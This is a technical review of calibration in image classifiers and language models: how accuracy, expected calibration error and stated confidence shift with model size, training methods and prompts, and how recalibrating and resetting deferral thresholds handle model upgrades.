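Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on familiar data. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the smaller model had 80.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.010, and the larger had 88.2% and 0.017. The larger model's average confidence must therefore have been higher, at least 86.5% compared with at most 81.6%. Longer pretraining had a similar effect. It raised one large ResNet's accuracy from 76.8% to 82.4% and its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

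On shifted data, such as blurred or pixelated pictures, the effect of size reversed in most families, and larger models were better calibrated. This was clearest after temperature scaling fitted on ordinary pictures. The reversal is likely because larger models lose less accuracy on shifted pictures, so the same confidence exceeds their accuracy by less.

Differences this small depend on how one calculates ECE. Minderer and colleagues found that, after temperature scaling, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models in one family looked better or worse calibrated. Sampling noise inflates ECE most when accuracy is near 50%. In a bin of 400 pictures, chance shifts the measured accuracy by about 0.02 on average if the true accuracy is 50%, but by 0.009 if it is 95%. The gap between these two errors is larger than the difference in ECE between the two Vision Transformers.

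#### Newer models are underconfident on familiar data

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three established networks (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate, but underconfidence gave them a higher ECE. The table gives the figures for one network of each generation and the range of average confidence consistent with those figures.

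| | Vision Transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 86.2% |
| ECE | 0.038 | 0.094 |
| Possible average confidence | 78.0–85.6% | 76.8–95.6% |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| Possible average confidence after scaling | 79.7–83.9% | 84.6–87.8% |

If ConvNeXt, the better model, is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is 76.8%, which is lower than the Vision Transformer's could be. After temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using one fitted number per model, ConvNeXt is more confident on average than the Vision Transformer.

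Architecture probably doesn't fully explain the underconfidence. ConvNeXt uses convolutions, while BEiT and EVA are transformers, yet all three were underconfident. Hekler and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt and BEiT further on four sets of medical images. On these images, the trade-off between accuracy and calibration disappeared, and the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, did best on both.

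Pretraining also complicates the effect of size. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Among models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size, but these models also differed in architecture, which makes the trend less certain. A Vision Transformer that started from pretrained weights was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so the improvement came from pretraining.

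This seems to conflict with the results of Minderer and colleagues, who found that the amount of pretraining data hardly mattered. After temperature scaling, one ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million pictures or 300 million. But they compared different amounts of pretraining, and then trained all their models on ImageNet's large training set. Roschewitz and colleagues compared models with and without pretraining, on tasks that sometimes had fewer than 40,000 training pictures. Some pretraining could easily help a lot when data are scarce, and more of it could add little.

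### Training methods that lower confidence

Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true label to all the others. Roschewitz and colleagues give the formula

ỹ = (1 − λ)y + λ/K

where y is 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest, K is the number of labels, and λ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With 1,000 labels and λ = 0.1, the target for the true label is 0.9001 and the target for each of the others is 0.0001. A network that matches these targets has a confidence of 0.9 and a softmax entropy of 1.46 bits on a picture with only one possible label. Without smoothing, the ideal entropy would be zero.

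The same formula applies to ambiguous pictures. If a label's true probability is q, the network minimizes its expected training loss by giving that label a probability of (1 − λ)q + λ/K. The confidence that minimizes this loss is therefore lower than the most likely label's true probability on every picture, except one where all labels are equally likely.

Minderer and colleagues tested this by training EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing. More smoothing lowered confidence. Before temperature scaling, the models trained with smoothing had the lowest ECE, but after scaling, the model trained without it was the best calibrated at every level of image corruption. In their main comparison, the only model family trained with label smoothing was also the only one that was strongly underconfident.

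The usual way to mix training images is to blend two pictures and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% dog and 30% ball gets the targets 0.7 and 0.3. The network is then trained on few targets of 1, and it tends to give less extreme probabilities to ordinary pictures as well. This is a side effect, whereas label smoothing sets lower targets for ordinary pictures directly. A network that could perfectly detect blending would still be right to give a clear, unblended picture a confidence of 1, so the size of the effect depends on how well the network separates blended pictures from unblended ones.

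Label smoothing could produce underconfidence as large as ConvNeXt's. Suppose a network with an accuracy of 86.2% would be calibrated without smoothing. With λ = 0.1, its average confidence falls to 0.9 × 86.2%, or 77.6%, which is 0.086 below its accuracy. Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.094. The match may be partly luck, since large networks trained without smoothing are often overconfident rather than calibrated, and λ might have been smaller. The possible causes that Hekler and colleagues list include architecture, pretraining data, regularisation and data augmentation, but they did not test these separately. The last two would include smoothing and mixing.

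Temperature scaling, which adjusts every prediction using a single number, removed more than four fifths of ConvNeXt's ECE. So the same correction for all pictures can fix most of its underconfidence, as one would expect if the training method lowers confidence everywhere. Replacing an older network with one trained this way could therefore raise entropy on most pictures, even if the new network is better at recognising every one of them.

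### Language models: tokens, meanings and stated confidence

For a language model, "confidence" can mean the probability of a token, the total probability of an answer across all its wordings, or the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. These three measures can change in different directions as models improve.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. Its answer starts with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's" 30% and "The" 20%, but always names Paris. The first token has an entropy of 1.49 bits, while the entropy over meanings is zero. If a better model varies its wording more, its token entropy will rise even if it is no less certain of the answer.

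Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured models' confidence in the meaning of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. They ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

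Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. As these models improve, their average confidence must therefore rise by roughly as much as their accuracy.

This is surprising because no part of the training refers to meanings. In the paper's example, a model gives answers meaning "Paris" a total probability of 0.7 on questions of a certain kind, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of all those answers together would reduce the training loss. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this sort can reduce its loss. They also argue, without a full proof, that training will find the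 adjustment if it is easy to learn. It is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will divide between meanings.

They tested this by training a small add-on for each of several base models to predict that division directly from the question. The models for which this was easy were also better calibrated.

The explanation predicts poor calibration when a model works through a problem in writing, since the model can't predict its final answer in advance. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples.

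#### Further training on feedback

Companies usually train a base model further before releasing it, first on examples of good answers and then on feedback, such as which of two answers people prefer. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), the evidence consistently shows that base models have a lower ECE than models trained to follow instructions. The paper cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which this further training increased ECE.

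The effect of further training on calibration depends on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and the version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much worse. Training on examples still minimises log loss, which penalises overconfidence, whereas training on preferences does not.

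Some kinds of feedback directly encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model can give one of two answers, which are right 60% and 40% of the time, and earns one point for each correct answer. If it gives them in those proportions, it earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points on average. If it always gives the first, it earns 0.6. Training for points will therefore push the model's confidence in the first answer, however it is worded, towards 1, even though that answer is still right only 60% of the time. In the experiments, models with further training were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident.

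Comparing a small base model with a large one that has also been trained on feedback mixes the effects of size and feedback training. Average confidence may rise more than accuracy because of the feedback, in which case the change would be weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Does scale improve stated confidence?

Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities, so many recent studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets, while accuracy rose with size in every model family. Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence, which stayed nearly fixed.

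The table shows one model family, Qwen2.5, on school science questions. The average confidence is calculated from the other figures, assuming that the three smallest models are overconfident in every bin. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Average stated confidence | AUROC |
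|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | about 83% | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | about 88% | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | about 98% | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 84–92% | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 89–94% | 0.655 |

Accuracy rises by 58 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, while average confidence rises by only about 6 to 11. Confidence doesn't always rise with accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model is more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter one but at least 5 points less confident on average.

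If stated confidence stays near a fixed level, a good enough model should eventually become underconfident, and there are signs of this on easy questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but all except the smallest model were consistently underconfident on easier science and reading questions. The paper suggests that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence, which would produce both errors.

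#### Results that agree and disagree

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that larger and more accurate models tend to state more reliable confidence. Among the twelve models tested, the large ones had an ECE near zero on multiple-choice medical questions, but all twelve had an ECE between 49% and 84% on short factual questions without answer options. On competition mathematics, however, GPT-4o was more accurate than a small Mistral model but far more overconfident when wrong.

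*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar pattern for 15 commercial models, using 200 unpublished questions. The larger model in each generation had the better Brier score, calculated here from the stated confidence in the chosen answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, both at 0.103, and GPT-5 at its standard setting scored 0.117. Newer models did not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, behind the older Gemini 2.5 models.

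The main scores in both studies reward accuracy as well as calibration. The score that *BAS* is named after gives s points for a right answer with stated confidence s, and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 90% confidence averages 0.67, while an equally calibrated model that always states 50% averages 0.15. A larger model can therefore score higher through greater accuracy alone, without being better calibrated.

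The Brier score, used this way, can also get worse as a model improves. A model that guesses among four options and states 25% confidence gets 0.1875. A model that rules out two wrong options on each question, picks one of the remaining two and states 50% gets a worse score, 0.25, even though it is more accurate and just as well calibrated. A score worse than the guessing baseline therefore doesn't prove that a model is poorly calibrated.

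The difference between stated confidence and accuracy avoids both problems. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in *Confidence Bench*, as we would expect if models had a fixed level of confidence. The companies have released newer models since, and a test of 200 questions is too small to establish whether underconfidence is now typical.

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, reached the opposite conclusion about scale. They had five models judge their own answers, and took the probability of the token for "correct", or a similar score, as the confidence. The smaller models were less accurate, but AUROC stayed in a narrow range. On general academic questions, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral had an AUROC of 0.72 with its best method, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4.1, although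 GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC, at 0.71 against Ministral's 0.62.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure, and both conclusions about scale could be correct. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks a model's answers, so halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged. ECE depends on the values themselves. A larger model can therefore have a much lower ECE because its accuracy has risen closer to its confidence, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

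Even ECE does not always improve with model size. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. From Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B version, the average true probability of success rose from 48.4% to 53.5%, but average stated confidence rose from 59.9% to 72.0%. ECE worsened from 0.142 to 0.185. The type of model mattered more than size. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. The reasoning models were also less confident on average (53.5% against 66.5%), and their guesses were slightly better.

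### From averages to single inputs

If average confidence falls, confidence must have fallen on some inputs. If the average falls by 1.2 percentage points, confidence must have fallen on more than 1.2% of inputs, because it can't fall by as much as 100 points on any of them. Assuming that ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin, it is therefore less confident than the Vision Transformer on more than 1.2% of ImageNet pictures before temperature scaling. After scaling, ConvNeXt has the higher average, which doesn't show whether it is less confident on any pictures, since rises on some can outweigh falls on others.

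In Shen's tests, Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly and had an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509. Its stated confidence was about right overall but hardly higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. If a newer version stated lower confidence on one of these questions, that would be weak evidence that the question was hard.

The life-expectancy questions are a rare case where researchers can check confidence one question at a time, because official life tables give the true probability for every guess. On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability averaged 9.6%. A better model should be much less confident on those questions. If the true probability for a question is 10%, lowering confidence from 34% to 10% is an improvement, but lowering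 it to 1% goes too far.

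## What should be done when an upgraded model is less certain on some inputs?

An upgraded model usually needs a new confidence threshold, and someone should check the inputs on which its certainty fell the most. The drop may well be an improvement, depending on whether the old model's confidence on those inputs was justified. How much harm the drop causes depends on what the system does with an uncertain prediction.

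### A system that defers below 0.8

A system with deferral accepts the model's answer when the model's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the input to a person. *GLiDE* (2026) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 in the earlier example of 90 cats and 10 dogs. Model A has a confidence of 0.9 on every picture, so it answers all 100 and gets 10 wrong. Model B has a confidence of 0.5 on 10 pictures, so it defers those and answers the other 90 correctly.

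Whether that is a good trade depends on what an error costs. Wu and colleagues give a right answer 1 point, a deferral 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. An answer that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. A threshold of 0.8 therefore suits someone who considers an error four times as bad as a right answer is good. On that scale, A scores 90 − 40 = 50 points and B scores 90.

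An upgrade from B can also go wrong. Suppose models C and D both learn to classify B's ten doubtful pictures correctly and with full confidence. But C's confidence falls from 1 to 0.7 on 30 of the cats that B already classified correctly with full confidence, though "cat" is still its first choice. D switches to "dog" on four of the cats that B classified this way, with a confidence of 0.85.

| Model | Accuracy with no deferral | Answered | Errors among answers | Deferred | Points |
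|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 95% | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| C | 100% | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| D | 96% | 100 | 4 | 0 | 80 |

C and D are both more accurate than B, but both make the system worse. C triples the number of pictures a person has to look at, although C would have labelled them all correctly. D is less certain than B about the four cats, but still too certain for the threshold to stop the errors.

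### Why the old threshold may not suit the new model

If a model is calibrated, its predictions with confidence of at least 0.8 are right at least 80% of the time. Otherwise, a threshold of 0.8 is only a cut-off on that model's own scale, which can change with an upgrade.

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, fine-tuned three sizes of Llama-2, a family of open language models from 2023, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding up their two highest confidence bins gives the share of inputs that would pass a threshold of 0.8:

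| Parameters | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 70% |
| 13 billion | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 64% |
| 70 billion | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 55% |

Replacing the smallest model with the largest and keeping the same threshold would raise deferrals from 30% of inputs to 45%, even though the largest model is more accurate. This is model C's problem on real data, but it doesn't happen on every task. When models of the same three sizes classified pairs of questions by whether they meant the same thing, the largest passed the threshold on 85% of inputs and the smallest on 81%.

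The result also depends on how the system measures confidence. When Rai and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence on the sentence task, the smallest model always stated at least 90%, so it would never have deferred. The largest would have deferred about 19% of inputs.

A single threshold can also fail one group of inputs while the totals improve. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studies a hospital model that puts the highest-risk patients on an alert list of fixed length. Adding a new kind of data lowered the ranking of patients who lacked that data. In one test, the list caught 4.9% of the admissions in that group, compared with 22.6% for a model retrained without the new data. The updated model still ranked patients within the group about as well as before, but their scores had dropped relative to other patients' scores. Restoring the group's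 old share of the list raised its catch rate to 22.4% and lowered the rate for all patients only from 40.6% to 40.1%. The model produces risk scores rather than confidence scores, but a deferral threshold could fail in the same way.

### Correct answers lost in updates

In research on model updates, a negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts these flips in five updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the new versions incorrectly answered 24.7% to 29.3% of the questions that the old ones had answered correctly. Overall accuracy rose in four of the five updates and fell by 0.6 percentage points in the other.

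Confidence gives some protection against such losses. Among the questions that the old version answered correctly, the new version's confidence distinguished the answers it got wrong from those it still got right fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. Sending low-confidence answers to a person would therefore catch many of the losses. But in practice nobody knows which old answers were right, and over all questions the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. Low confidence is thus a reasonable sign that an answer may be wrong, even though it is poor at showing whether the update caused the error. For one update tested on programming problems, confidence did no better than chance even among the problems that the old version had solved.

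Sheng and Lu also tried using signals that compare the two versions to pick the riskiest 10% of inputs and send them back to the old model. In three trials, this recovered 27% to 31% of the correct answers lost in the upgrade, but it also gives up answers that only the new model gets right. Only one trial had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on 164 programming problems. That is about three problems, so it is weak evidence for the method.

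Sheng and Lu ran each model only once per question, so some of these flips are noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two of the same model pairs on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, asking each question ten times and counting a change only if it was larger than the variation between repeated answers would explain. Each update made the model reliably worse on roughly one question in ten, although both raised overall accuracy. The number of these losses was higher than chance would produce for the Llama update but not for the Qwen update. Both studies measured accuracy, so they don't show how often the new versions merely became less certain.

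### Confidence changes with the wording

An upgrade often comes with a new prompt, which can by itself change a language model's confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which adjusts for length. Confidence averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. If a system defers whenever confidence is below 0.8, a change like that could take it from deferring nearly every input to answering a large share of them.

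The ranking of the answers by confidence changed too. AUROC averaged 0.757 in the original prompt and 0.568 after the bare question. Since rescaling confidence can't change AUROC, no new threshold or temperature would make up for the wrong context.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence on eleven language models and found most of the methods fairly robust to changes in the prompt. They compared prompts with the same meaning, whereas most of the shift that Kim and Kang saw came from changing what the prompt asked for, so the two findings are compatible. Rewording a request is therefore less risky than adding or removing an instruction. However, many of the ten methods gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings, so a steady confidence score isn't necessarily informative.

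A model's stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Wu and colleagues found that models were much less overconfident on short factual questions when asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each than when asked for one answer and its probability. A comparison between an old and a new model should therefore use the same request for both.

### What each remedy can fix

#### Refitting the temperature

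Refitting the temperature is the easiest remedy, and it would help with model C. Any temperature of 0.61 or lower raises C's confidence on the 30 cats from 0.7 to at least 0.8, so the system answers them.

Temperature scaling can't correct model D's errors on the four pictures, because "dog" scores higher than "cat" on them at every temperature. A high enough temperature could lower D's confidence on these pictures below 0.8, so they would be deferred instead of misclassified, but it would also lower confidence on other pictures.

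In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), temperature scaling reduced a road accident classifier's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.033. The scaling did not change the predicted labels, so it helps only with choosing which records a person should review.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change that choice in ways that moving the threshold would not. The predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.69 for the first and 0.82 for the second, so only the second passes a threshold of 0.8.

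A model may still be of little use after a very successful recalibration. Wu and colleagues refitted the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B on factual questions with a flexible curve that never reverses the order of two answers. ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and the model's score on their scale rose from −2.97 to 0.02. But the model answers only 19.4% of these questions correctly, and stating 19.4% confidence in every answer would also score about 0.02. After recalibration, the model's stated confidence no longer misled users, but it still hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

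#### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold leaves the model's probabilities alone. For model C, lowering the threshold to 0.7 would restore all 30 answers. One can choose the new value by different criteria, and they needn't agree:

- The cost of an error, as in the formula above. This works only if the model is calibrated.
- A limit on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *SafeGround* (2026) sets this limit with a statistical bound, so that luck in the tuning data doesn't make a threshold look safe.
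- A target number of deferrals. *ReDAct* (2026) does this for a small model that passes difficult decisions to a larger one.
- A limit on the correct answers that the system gives up. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses this when adding the option to abstain to an existing model.

Checking the second criterion takes a lot of data. Model B answered 90 pictures without an error, but this only shows, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below about 3.3%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 answers without an error. A team that tries many thresholds on the same data needs even more, because one threshold may look good by chance.

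#### Prediction sets

A prediction set replaces the single answer with a list of plausible labels. The standard method, conformal prediction, needs n labelled inputs that the model did not train on. Each input's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives its true label. To include the true label 90% of the time, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as a cutoff. With 99 inputs, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the cutoff is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

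With that cut-off, a picture with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one label, while a picture with scores of 0.5 and 0.5 gets both. This suits the photograph of a Dalmatian with a soccer ball, because the second label is useful to whoever reviews it.

The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones, but it holds only on average. A method that includes the true label for all of 900 easy pictures and for none of 100 hard ones still reaches 90%. The guarantee therefore does not apply to any single input on which certainty fell. The cut-off also has to be recalculated for each new model.

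#### Averaging several models

Averaging the predictions of several networks removes some of the flips caused by randomness in training. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that this reduces negative flips but takes a lot of compute, because every input has to go through every network. Averaging can't help with an input that all the networks get wrong.

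Some systems defer when the networks in an ensemble disagree, and this rule also needs a new threshold after an upgrade. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained groups of simple networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. Making the networks 128 times wider roughly halved their disagreement on the clothing, from 0.228 to 0.110, while accuracy on the digits barely changed. Disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks, but with a threshold chosen for the narrow networks, the wide ones would accept more of the clothing.

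#### Training the update to agree with the old model

The remedies so far leave the model unchanged. Another option is to train the new model to match the old one's outputs on training examples that the old one got right. Ricci and colleagues do this, but they also train the new model to match a second model, trained from scratch on all the data, and adjust the raw scores during training to protect the classes that the old model already knew. In their ImageNet test, which added new classes to a ResNet-18, the method reduced negative flips from 9.15% to about 6%. One version left overall error almost unchanged (32.8% against 32.9%), while the other raised it to 34.1%.

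Adding classes disrupts a model's old answers more than an ordinary upgrade does. Without a remedy, error on the original classes rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, so part of the remedy's improvement comes from preventing this overall rise in error.

This is the only one of these remedies that could prevent model D's errors without a second model at run time. However, it could also preserve the old model's overconfidence. Model A was right about five of the ten doubtful pictures, but its confidence was 0.9, which nothing in the pictures justified. An update trained to agree with A on such pictures would lose the well-calibrated confidence of 0.5 that makes B better. Matching the old model's predicted labels rather than its confidence would reduce this risk.

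### When the data change

Recalibration and new thresholds rely on a sample of labelled inputs, and they can do harm if later inputs are very different from that sample. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet pictures, then tested the networks on pictures with five levels of corruption, such as noise, blur or fog. Scaling helped the newer networks at the two mildest levels, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two worst. Scaling also raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an older network misclassifies them.

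This is probably because these networks start out underconfident. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77% on ordinary pictures, so the fitted temperature raises its confidence. On badly blurred pictures, its accuracy and average unscaled confidence might both fall to 60%. The two then match by accident, and scaling makes the network overconfident. Recalibration is still worthwhile, because even under severe shift the newer networks had a lower ECE after scaling than the older ones, but it makes sense to include some difficult pictures when testing the fitted temperature.

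Deferral itself can stop working. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and withheld the least confident 10% of predictions. On ordinary data, this raised accuracy on the rest. As the data shifted further, the gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, withholding predictions lowered accuracy. Many of the errors had high confidence, so no confidence threshold could have filtered them out.

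*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) concludes that operators have to keep monitoring a threshold after release and reset it when the inputs, or the meaning of the labels, change. That requires a steady supply of new labels, including some for inputs that the model answered with high confidence, because people who label only the deferred inputs will never see the confident errors.

### A short release check

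These steps can show whether a loss of certainty is a reason to delay an upgrade:

1. Choose a fixed set of labelled test inputs that neither model trained on. Include enough inputs from any group that could fall behind, such as patients without lab tests. Use the same prompt and the same measure of confidence for both models.
2. Run several seeds of each model where possible. If only one trained copy exists and it samples its answers, ask each question several times. In Cacioli's comparison, a single run missed 42% of the questions that had really changed, and 25% of the changes it did flag were noise. Three samples per question were enough for fairly reliable results, though repeated samples can't reveal differences between training runs.
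3. Fit the new model's temperature and threshold on separate inputs. Then compare coverage and selective risk with the old system's, overall and for each group.
4. List the changes by input, with both models' answers, confidence and entropy, and whether the system would now defer. Sort the list by the rise in entropy, and measure the top of it again with fresh runs, because some of the largest rises will be chance.
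5. Ask several people to label the inputs with the largest confirmed rises, without showing them either model's answer. If people disagree about a picture, the new model's doubt is probably justified. If they all give the old model's answer, the upgrade has lost something. A few such losses may be an acceptable price for better results elsewhere, but if many of them have something in common, the old model should keep handling that kind of input until someone has fixed the new one.
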